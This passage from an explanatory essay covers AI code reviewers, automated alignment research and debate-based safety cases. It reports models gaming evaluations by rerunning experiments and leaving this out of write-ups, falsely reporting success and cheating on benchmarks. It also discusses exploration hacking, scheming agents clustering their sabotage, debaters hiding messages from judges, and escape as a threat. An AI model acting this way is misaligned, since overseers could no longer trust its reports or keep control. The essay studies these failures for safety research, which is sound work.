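| Claude Opus 4.8 | Thorough | 75.5% | 52.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Thorough | 71.3% | 54.0% | 5.4 |

Finding 64% of the naturally occurring bugs that human reviewers had missed is a strong result for critique, since earlier critique experiments included very few errors of this kind. The share of bugs caught, averaged over both groups, also rose quickly, from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) to 71.9% with Opus 5 (July).

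For every 100 changes in the second group, GPT-5.6 Sol caught five more of the known bugs with thorough instructions than with standard ones, but made about 180 more comments. Some of the extra comments may describe other real bugs, which the test doesn't count. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the thorough instructions, possibly because it already made many comments with the standard ones.

Every model did worse on the bugs discovered after merging, and even this group leaves out bugs that nobody has found. People wrote many of these changes, some as early as 2015. The test therefore doesn't show how well a model finds the errors that remain in code written by an AI trained against a checker.

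Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. Reviewers could identify only 23% of these bugs from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of those in the open-source projects. OpenAI was right to give its reviewer access to the whole repository, but access alone was not enough. The leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of attempts but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They also seldom ran the program, and running code made up only about 8% of the steps across all the models.

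In one case from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models relied on both. In another case, Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Running the program might have revealed either mistake. AI coding agents usually write the comments and the description as well as the code, so confident explanations of wrong code could often mislead reviewers.

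### When silence counts as approval

Trębacz says that people inside OpenAI have started to rely on the reviewer and might assume that its approval means the code is safe to deploy. That would be a mistake with any reviewer, but especially with one that withholds uncertain comments. In the earlier example, it would post no comment on the swapped file despite estimating a 40% chance of a real bug.

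The reviewer could reduce this misunderstanding by reporting what it checked and what it was unsure about. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for developers building their own reviewer, instead call for an overall verdict, either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a confidence score. The score could warn careful readers that the verdict is uncertain, but busy readers may look only at the verdict.

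OpenAI answers that the reviewer is a support tool and one of several layers of defense, alongside measures such as monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. Trębacz and colleagues say it should not replace careful human judgment. Even when people stay involved, the reviewer's comments may change what they look for. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

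Many AI-written code changes now get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests by AI agents in a large collection from 2025 had no record of human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of changes from contributors running fleets of agents.

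One team at OpenAI has gone further and given almost all code review to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's product, which has about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Engineers may review changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, requests more reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they all approve it. It often merges the result itself.

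In this arrangement, the critic makes the decision instead of helping a human judge make it. Repeated revision also selects for errors that the reviewing agents miss, much as training on a judge's verdicts does, although the model doesn't learn from the process.

Lopopolo says that having few checks before merging would be irresponsible in a slower project but is often right here because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The policy is reasonable for bugs that soon cause a visible failure in a product used mainly inside the company. It protects less well against a bug like the one in `open_safe`, which might go unnoticed until someone has read the wrong file.

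## Checking alignment research done by AI

Lopopolo's team can let agents merge their own code because most mistakes show up soon and are easy to fix. Mistakes in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, are harder to catch early and to fix. If researchers wrongly conclude that a new model is safe, they may find out only after its developer has deployed it. Some developers nevertheless hope to have AI agents do much of this research, which would leave people with more to check than they could read.

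In a paper written at the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that having AI do alignment research could end in disaster even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. One co-author, Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote the original proposal for debate.

### From experiments to a verdict on safety

One plan for using AI in alignment research starts with an agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. This agent helps study the next, more capable model. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. A mistaken assessment can therefore lead to a scheming model helping to assess all the later ones.

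Some of the work is easy to check, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. But the assessment also depends on fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues single out two. One is deciding what the results mean. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on the substitute reveals about the real danger. The other task is combining many uncertain results into a single probability.

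Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a bus in a photo without being able to define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the widespread belief in the aether among nineteenth-century physicists, who had no evidence for it but thought light waves needed a medium to travel through. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but a similar mistake in alignment might not be discovered until a misaligned model is deployed.

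These judgments also come up throughout work that looks mechanical. An agent testing a model for dangerous behavior decides which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the report. A reviewer who sees only the final numbers can't check any of those choices.

### Why AI errors may escape review

Human research also contains undetected errors, but in their abstract, Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect worse from AI. First, selecting work that reviewers approve leaves the errors they are least likely to catch. Second, agents may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is about. Third, the solution to aligning a superhuman system might rest on concepts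 or arguments that people can't follow. Fourth, agents with the same weights, training and data will tend to make the same mistakes across many papers. The paper's introduction adds that the volume of work puts pressure on reviewers to read quickly.

Some of these reasons have more support than others. People have measured the effect of selection by approval, at least in small models. There is also some evidence for shared mistakes, such as Litvak's finding that rerunning the same model turned up no new errors. The file name is only an illustration, and it is a prediction that future systems will make arguments nobody can follow.

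Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those tests show that models misreport their work when a task is too hard for them, but not that a careful reviewer would be fooled.

### Ten studies with one shared flaw

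The overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers show that scheming is very unlikely if they are independent, but they are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose that before any studies, the chance that the model is scheming is 20%. A model that isn't scheming gets a reassuring result 90% of the time, and a scheming model gets one 45% of the time. But all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies can't detect scheming, so a scheming model also gets a reassuring result 90% of the time.

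One reassuring study lowers the chance of scheming from 20% to 12%. That figure is correct and already allows for the possible flaw. The mistake comes from applying the same reduction ten times, as if each study had its own separate 10% chance of being flawed. With a shared flaw, the right calculation after n reassuring studies is

odds of scheming = starting odds × (f + (1 − f) × 0.5ⁿ)

where f is the chance that the shared assumption is false and the starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

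| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming, if studies were independent | Chance of scheming, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the true risk is about 40 times the risk calculated by assuming the studies are independent. The ten provide slightly less evidence than four independent studies would. Ninety more of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, because 0.5ⁿ shrinks towards zero but f stays the same. One more study of equal strength that relied on a different assumption would cut the risk from 2.5% to 1.4%.

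With real evidence, reviewers don't know the value of f or which studies depend on it. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously linked, but other links are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

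Reviewers could rely on a few key papers instead of reading all the research, but if an agent chooses the papers, they have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read, but the condensed studies could repeat a flaw in the original research and still score well, because the score is based on agreement with the original conclusions.

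### Why debate and recursive methods fall short

Debate is one of several methods that break a hard question into easier ones. In recursive reward modeling, people evaluate a model's work with the help of other models trained on easier parts of the evaluation. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, then trains the next model on the combined answer.

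One problem Bowkis and colleagues see is that some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy. For example, a judge assessing a model may have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model. Experts might disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

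The other problem is combining the answers. In the prime-counting debate, the judge just adds them, but that doesn't work for the ten studies. A judge could correctly find each of the ten sound and still arrive at 0.06%.

An opponent could help here by pointing out that all ten studies share an assumption. The judge would then have to estimate the probability that the assumption is false. Raising that estimate from 1% to 30% raises the calculated chance of scheming from 0.3% to 7%. Neither debater can settle that probability by quoting a passage or running a program. If both debaters are copies of the model that did the research, they may take the assumption for granted and never mention it.

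The main alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks. But researchers can't find out whether it has without a way to evaluate the harder tasks, which they still lack.

### What AI-written research has looked like so far

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after the researchers adjusted for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

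Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

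Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. This makes them hard to critique, because a critic that reads only the write-up has no false sentence to quote. Every error that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed was a deletion of this sort. The Epoch researchers could compare the write-ups with the transcripts, and a critic or debater that checks research would need the same access.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, obtained ground truth in another way. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's results and scored them two and one out of six, both clear rejections, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The results for AI critique were more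 encouraging. The agent had AI reviewers read its drafts over dozens of rounds, and they never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of redesigning the experiments.

Neither experiment tested AI research that is both wrong and convincing. Kirgis and colleagues' two papers were visibly poor, and the original authors knew that an AI had written them. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing debate on subtly sabotaged research. In this November pilot, debate gave little or no benefit over a lone model judge.

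### The optimistic reply

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In his view, they don't need to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves, because if people could eventually do it, such a model could too. He expects people to be able to read and understand the model's work, since it would be human-level research in their own field.

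Leike also reports that, by one measure, models became much better behaved over the course of 2025, and that fairly simple changes to training removed some serious problems. The measure comes from tests at Anthropic in which an AI auditor tries to get a model to misbehave in invented scenarios and a second model judges the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but says that other tests and users' impressions agree with it. Where researchers' taste is hard to teach, he suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times.

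Replication by the same model would remove chance findings such as Epoch's lucky reruns. It would not correct a shared assumption, because the hundredth replication in the table adds almost nothing. Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

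He answers that much of alignment research doesn't have to be fuzzy, because researchers can turn it into something they can measure. Anthropic's agents have since done well on such problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had them look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days. According to Anthropic, the agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the best method recovered only 47% on a coding task and that the gains did not carry over to production. Some agents also tried to cheat. One ignored the weak model altogether after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right.

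Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They choose problems for which benchmarks, rather than a person's opinion, determine whether a fix works. Their agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap they close on each, so they can't succeed by improving on only some of them. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

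For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. This did not happen when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, which fits the idea that several benchmarks from different sources are less likely to share the same weakness.

Their system also includes safeguards against misleading write-ups. An agent must describe its method before it sees any results and can't change the description afterward. A second model compares the description with the code and rejects the description if an important detail is missing. The researchers still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases where agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, much as Epoch's models had done. They excluded these runs, but their monitoring may have missed other cheating.

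These results are a good reason to automate the measurable part of the work. But people chose the benchmarks, and someone still has to judge what the scores imply about a more capable model. Anthropic describes its audits as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and has not tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training. Researchers also disagree about which problems are measurable. Leike includes scalable oversight because researchers can calculate the share of the performance gap recovered, while Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. The calculation needs correct labels, so it covers only questions that someone can already answer.

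AI auditors can also be unreliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to investigate other models. With simple rewards, it learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better, and adding models with no hidden behaviors kept false alarms rare. The auditor then performed as well as a much larger model. The researchers could notice and fix the problem because they had planted the hidden behaviors themselves and knew what a correct report would contain.

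Bowkis and colleagues' warning does not mean they are pessimistic. In an August 2026 debate, which the forum user gustaf published in *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. Leike writes that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet.

### Which observations would favor each side

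If nobody found a serious error in a long run of AI-written papers, that would not settle the dispute. Leike would expect this result if the research is good, and Bowkis and colleagues would expect it if reviewers can't see what is wrong. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need tests whose answers don't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

Such tests can use unpublished research, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend completed projects that a model can't have seen. Leike's position becomes stronger if agents begin to reach the same conclusions as the original researchers and their write-ups agree with their logs, and weaker if independent reviewers start to find the agents' papers convincing while the conclusions stay wrong. Blind reviewers have already accepted at least two AI-written papers, one for a 2025 workshop and one for the main program of ACL 2025, a language-technology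 conference. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that such reviewers may not establish whether a finding is correct, so these acceptances give little support to either side.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while people with AI assistance look for them. A variant could test how reviewers combine evidence. The organizers would build a collection in which many studies share one flaw, and ask reviewers how confident they are after reading three, ten and a hundred studies. Reviewers who recognize the shared flaw should stop becoming more confident after the first few. If reviewers keep becoming more confident, and an opponent in a debate doesn't change that, the concern about combining evidence is justified.

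For the measurable problems, the test is whether improvements last through further training and show up on benchmarks that people build afterward. This test will matter more once agents also design the benchmarks, because a flaw in a benchmark affects all the research that relies on it.

The safety assessments themselves are the hardest to test. In the example, one developer would report a 0.06% chance that its model is scheming, and a more careful one would report 2.5%. Both would most likely deploy a model that isn't scheming. Even if the careful developer is right, only about one in 40 such models would be scheming on average, and someone would still have to detect it.

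## A safety case built on debate

A developer has to defend its estimate of the chance that a model is scheming before deploying the model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest one for a model trained through debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It is still useful as a list of what a developer would have to show.

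### The use it assumes

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to answer questions in its own AI research. The questions are conceptual or empirical, such as how an agent that operates a computer should store its context, and exclude value judgments. Each would take a person roughly 5 to 15 working days to answer.

The model runs as two copies. One helps researchers plan their work but can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other does research in a datacenter with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacenter. Before anyone uses it, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the paper must pass every time.

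These restrictions are intended to keep the stakes low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The argument would not cover a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single decision.

Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases depart from this practice and mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. The objection has less force here, because Buhl and colleagues chose the training method, the offline datacenter and the resets to make the argument work. But they identify three ways the research agent could do harm (false research, malicious code in its output, and escape) and work through only the first.

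### What the developer has to show

The argument has four main claims. Honesty, in this safety case, simply means giving correct answers.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays the debate game well | Proof that good play is feasible, and assurance that the model did not hold back in training | Some theory, and no reliable test for holding back |
| Good play means mostly correct answers | Proofs about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Proofs that hold under conditions, and mixed experiments |
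| The model stays honest in deployment | A working system for continued training | A plan |
| The remaining errors can't do serious harm | An analysis of how the model could cause harm | An outline for one of the three dangers |

#### Good play

A model plays the game well when neither side could win more by changing its strategy. If further training brings little improvement, the model has settled on a strategy, but perhaps not the best one. Kenton and colleagues' solver and critic levelled off in this way. According to Buhl and colleagues, the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

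One possible test for exploration hacking is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, the researchers would take that as evidence against exploration hacking. They list several other ideas but know of no robust method, which they call a major gap. They also describe their view that exploration hacking is the main danger as "mostly a hunch".

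#### From good play to correct answers

For the questions that matter, nobody has correct answers to compare with the model's. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, impractical to run, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each line of dispute. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are nearly always true.

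The procedure could fail even with good judges. An experienced researcher may recognize a bad plan after seeing many like it, but be unable to explain the reasons step by step. A debater could also use one word in two senses. It might defend the claim that `open_safe` is "safe" by showing that the function blocks `..`, and elsewhere use "safe" to mean that the function refuses every outside file. A judge who sees only one branch of the argument would not notice. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that some arguments may depend on concepts the judge can't understand.

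Experiments have tested only part of this claim. Elasky and colleagues describe their work as testing one prerequisite, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers. Debate did this for some pairs of models.

#### Honesty that lasts

A model might become less honest when it meets new kinds of questions, or it might have behaved well only because it was in training. The proposed solution is to keep training the model indefinitely. The company puts every answer and action through debate and regularly updates the model on the results. This is reasonable if the stakes are low, but if they are high, a single bad action could do serious damage before the next update.

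#### Tolerance of errors

A scheming model might make its few remaining errors where they do the most harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. On average, it takes one bad action per run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could pick one run in ten at random, take ten bad actions in it and behave perfectly in the others. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, and it would sabotage a tenth of its research. A limit on the average error rate guarantees only that

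share of runs sabotaged ≤ (actions per run × error rate) / bad actions needed

To promise more, the developer would have to show that errors don't cluster. Resets don't prevent this kind of clustering, because the agent can choose at random without remembering earlier runs. Buhl and colleagues also note that copies of one system might coordinate across resets without communicating.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

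Experiments revealed a problem with the claim that debate leads to correct answers, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It is actually the product of two different 300-digit primes that nobody has revealed. If the number were prime, it would have no divisor between 2 and its square root, so Alice splits that range into ten equal parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no divisor. Nine of these claims are true, and the one about the part containing the smaller prime is false.

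Her opponent, Bob, knows that she is wrong because a fast test shows that the number is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Under the original rules, Bob has to say which part contains the divisor. He can only guess, with one chance in ten of being right. Alice then splits that part into ten, and Bob has to guess again. Getting down to a single number would take about 300 rounds. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, and she doesn't need to know to make her argument.

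This is an obfuscated argument. In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues described, the honest side could always tell which half was wrong because debaters in their theory have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may not be able to tell. The judge can't just take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

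An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can then find a wrong step with reasonable effort, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice's trick no longer works, because she would have to list every possible divisor. But honest debaters have to write everything out too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that defending a large change to a program would require documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

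### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate again follows only one branch of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
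4. They repeat the process with that claim until what remains is simple enough for a human judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates turn out to be, provided she named the right direction.

In the prime-number debate, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice can't tell which is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she tries the same trick again, he will be off by about one point. Obfuscation therefore gains her almost nothing.

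Now suppose Alice is honest and has a sound argument with ten steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob can make the same claim the honest Bob made, that one step is false and each has a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each step, so Alice earns very little for exposing him. The rules can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one.

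#### The stability condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, however the errors are distributed among its claims,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × highest chance of error in any one claim

A lower ρ is better. The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10, because if exactly one of its steps is wrong each time, each step can have just a 10% chance of error while the conclusion is certain to fail.

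Their main example of a stable argument is about whether most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose there are 60 studies and Alice says 40 find an effect. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. If she says only 31 find an effect, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 31.

The difference compounds over several levels of argument, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 30,000 if ρ is 31. Judging every branch, with 60 claims at each split, would take 216,000 judgments.

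When an argument is unstable, Alice tends to lose even if she is right. The protocol then fails to give a useful answer, but it doesn't reward a wrong one. A developer could therefore use the protocol safely without knowing which questions have stable arguments, but might get few answers.

#### What the proof leaves open

The proof guarantees that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't show how to train him. The construction uses the true answers at every step, and a developer doesn't have them. Guan and Hou tried this kind of debate with small models, which settled into strategies that exploited the estimator instead.

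Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2 to the power of 3q when Alice splits each claim into q smaller ones. This part of the factor is 64 for two smaller claims and about a billion for ten, so covering sixty studies in one split would be far out of reach. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An early version of the main theorem had an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

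*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limitations. In its protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice is lying about the majority in the drug example, at least 10 of the 40 studies she relies on don't support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

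Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not analyze. Sensitive arguments are therefore a problem for any debate protocol that does this, not just prover-estimator debate.

### Do real tasks have stable arguments?

The evidence on stability is a handful of examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and legal arguments, but not in mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support the stability claim and left its place in their diagram blank.

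Code often looks more like mathematics. If a program works only when all of its 500 functions are correct, the obvious argument that it works has a ρ of 500. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author provide enough tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. That would help with many bugs, but a hundred tests of `open_safe` with `..` in the path would all pass without covering `/safedir_private`.

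AI research probably includes both arguments that survive a failed claim and arguments that a single failed claim can overturn. Several experiments may support a finding, while each relies on a long chain of code and analysis. Researchers could measure how common each kind is by writing out the argument for each conclusion in completed projects and calculating how many claims would have to fail to overturn it.

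Stability also doesn't help when ten studies share one doubtful assumption, as in the example based on Bowkis and colleagues' paper. A conclusion that depends on one assumption can be perfectly stable, with a ρ of 1. The debaters would reach the assumption quickly, but the judge would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### How many judgments a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their basic method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step Bob means, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results it depends on. Counted in bits (single yes-or-no digits), this comes to

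bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

The limit is about 23 bits for a computation with a million steps and about 43 bits for one with a trillion. Nearly all of these bits only identify the disputed step, which is the only step the judge evaluates. The number of bits provably grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that an efficient debate can settle.

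This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob never misses an error, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The researchers leave open whether the number stays this low when debaters have realistic limits, or when the judge is a person answering questions about human values. The whole debate is also long, because Alice has to write down a million results even though the judge may read only 23 bits.

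The efficiency has a drawback for human judges, because when a whole debate depends on one judgment, a mistake in that judgment decides the outcome.

### Mistakes that judges share

A judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many training debates, but systematic ones don't, and debaters can learn to exploit them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes a jury of human judges, which helps when the jurors' errors are fairly independent but can make matters worse when they share a bias.

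If each of 11 jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong about a question, the majority will be wrong about 8% of the time. But when a common misconception raises each juror's chance of being wrong to 70%, the majority will be wrong about 92% of the time. A jury therefore helps a debater who can steer the dispute toward questions about which such misconceptions are common.

Judges may not be able to protect themselves by reasoning more carefully. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about short mystery stories in which a debater could exploit a cognitive bias. Many explained their verdicts in writing, and the biases influenced them whatever kind of evidence they cited. The type of evidence did matter for accuracy. In one story, 12 of the 19 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 2 of the 13 who cited opportunity,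 though these groups are small.

#### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving proposes another partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute. It lets Bob replace the judge's answers on a small share of questions, such as 1%. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about any 1% of questions.

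It is hard to decide which questions the 1% error rate refers to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could steer most of their disputes toward those questions, and the judge could then be wrong in most debates. The developer can see which questions the debates end on, but would still need to find out how often people answer them correctly.

A reader of the post raised the opposite problem. The questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If Bob chooses which answers to replace after he learns the topic, he could replace every relevant answer, and an honest Alice would lose.

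It is also unclear how to set the share when nobody knows the true answers. One comment suggests raising it until debate stops producing useful research and then lowering it a little. As the comment acknowledges, that would set the share by what is workable rather than what is safe.

### Steering a judge with true statements

Even if every verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater who argues this deserves to win. If that debater also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, it can win with true evidence about rust and missed inspections while leaving out equally good evidence of a design fault.

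Hidden messages can be analyzed mathematically in a form of doubly-efficient debate. For each step of a computation, one debater reports the probability that the result is 1, and the protocol sets the result to 1 with that probability. The opponent can object if a report is too far from the correct probability. The debater can send a hidden message by shifting its reports slightly up or down while staying within that limit.

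Suppose the true probability is 50% at every step, and the debater reports 51% to send one message and 49% to send the other. Someone who sees 100 results can guess the message correctly about 58% of the time. Someone who sees 10,000 can do so about 98% of the time. Every report is nearly right, and the verdict is about as reliable as before. In general, Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to

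number of rounds × (size of the shift)²

until there is nothing left to reveal. A long debate can therefore convey a lot even if each shift is tiny.

Their remedy also lets the opponent object to a drift in one direction over many rounds. Checking four times as many rounds can reveal a drift half as large, but it gives the judge more to check. The remedy limits only the strategy they study, and a debater could find other ways to choose among true statements.

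Holland and colleagues did not test their idea on people or language models, and revealing extra information is not always harmful. But models already mislead by omission, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment did. Buhl and colleagues accept that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims might miss ones that are true but subtly misleading. They suggest also debating each action the agent takes during the research, but expect this to help only somewhat.

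### The disagreement between Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving is a co-author of the safety case and of both papers with Brown-Cohen. In August 2026, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. Irving disputed Yudkowsky's view that current institutions could not align a superintelligence.

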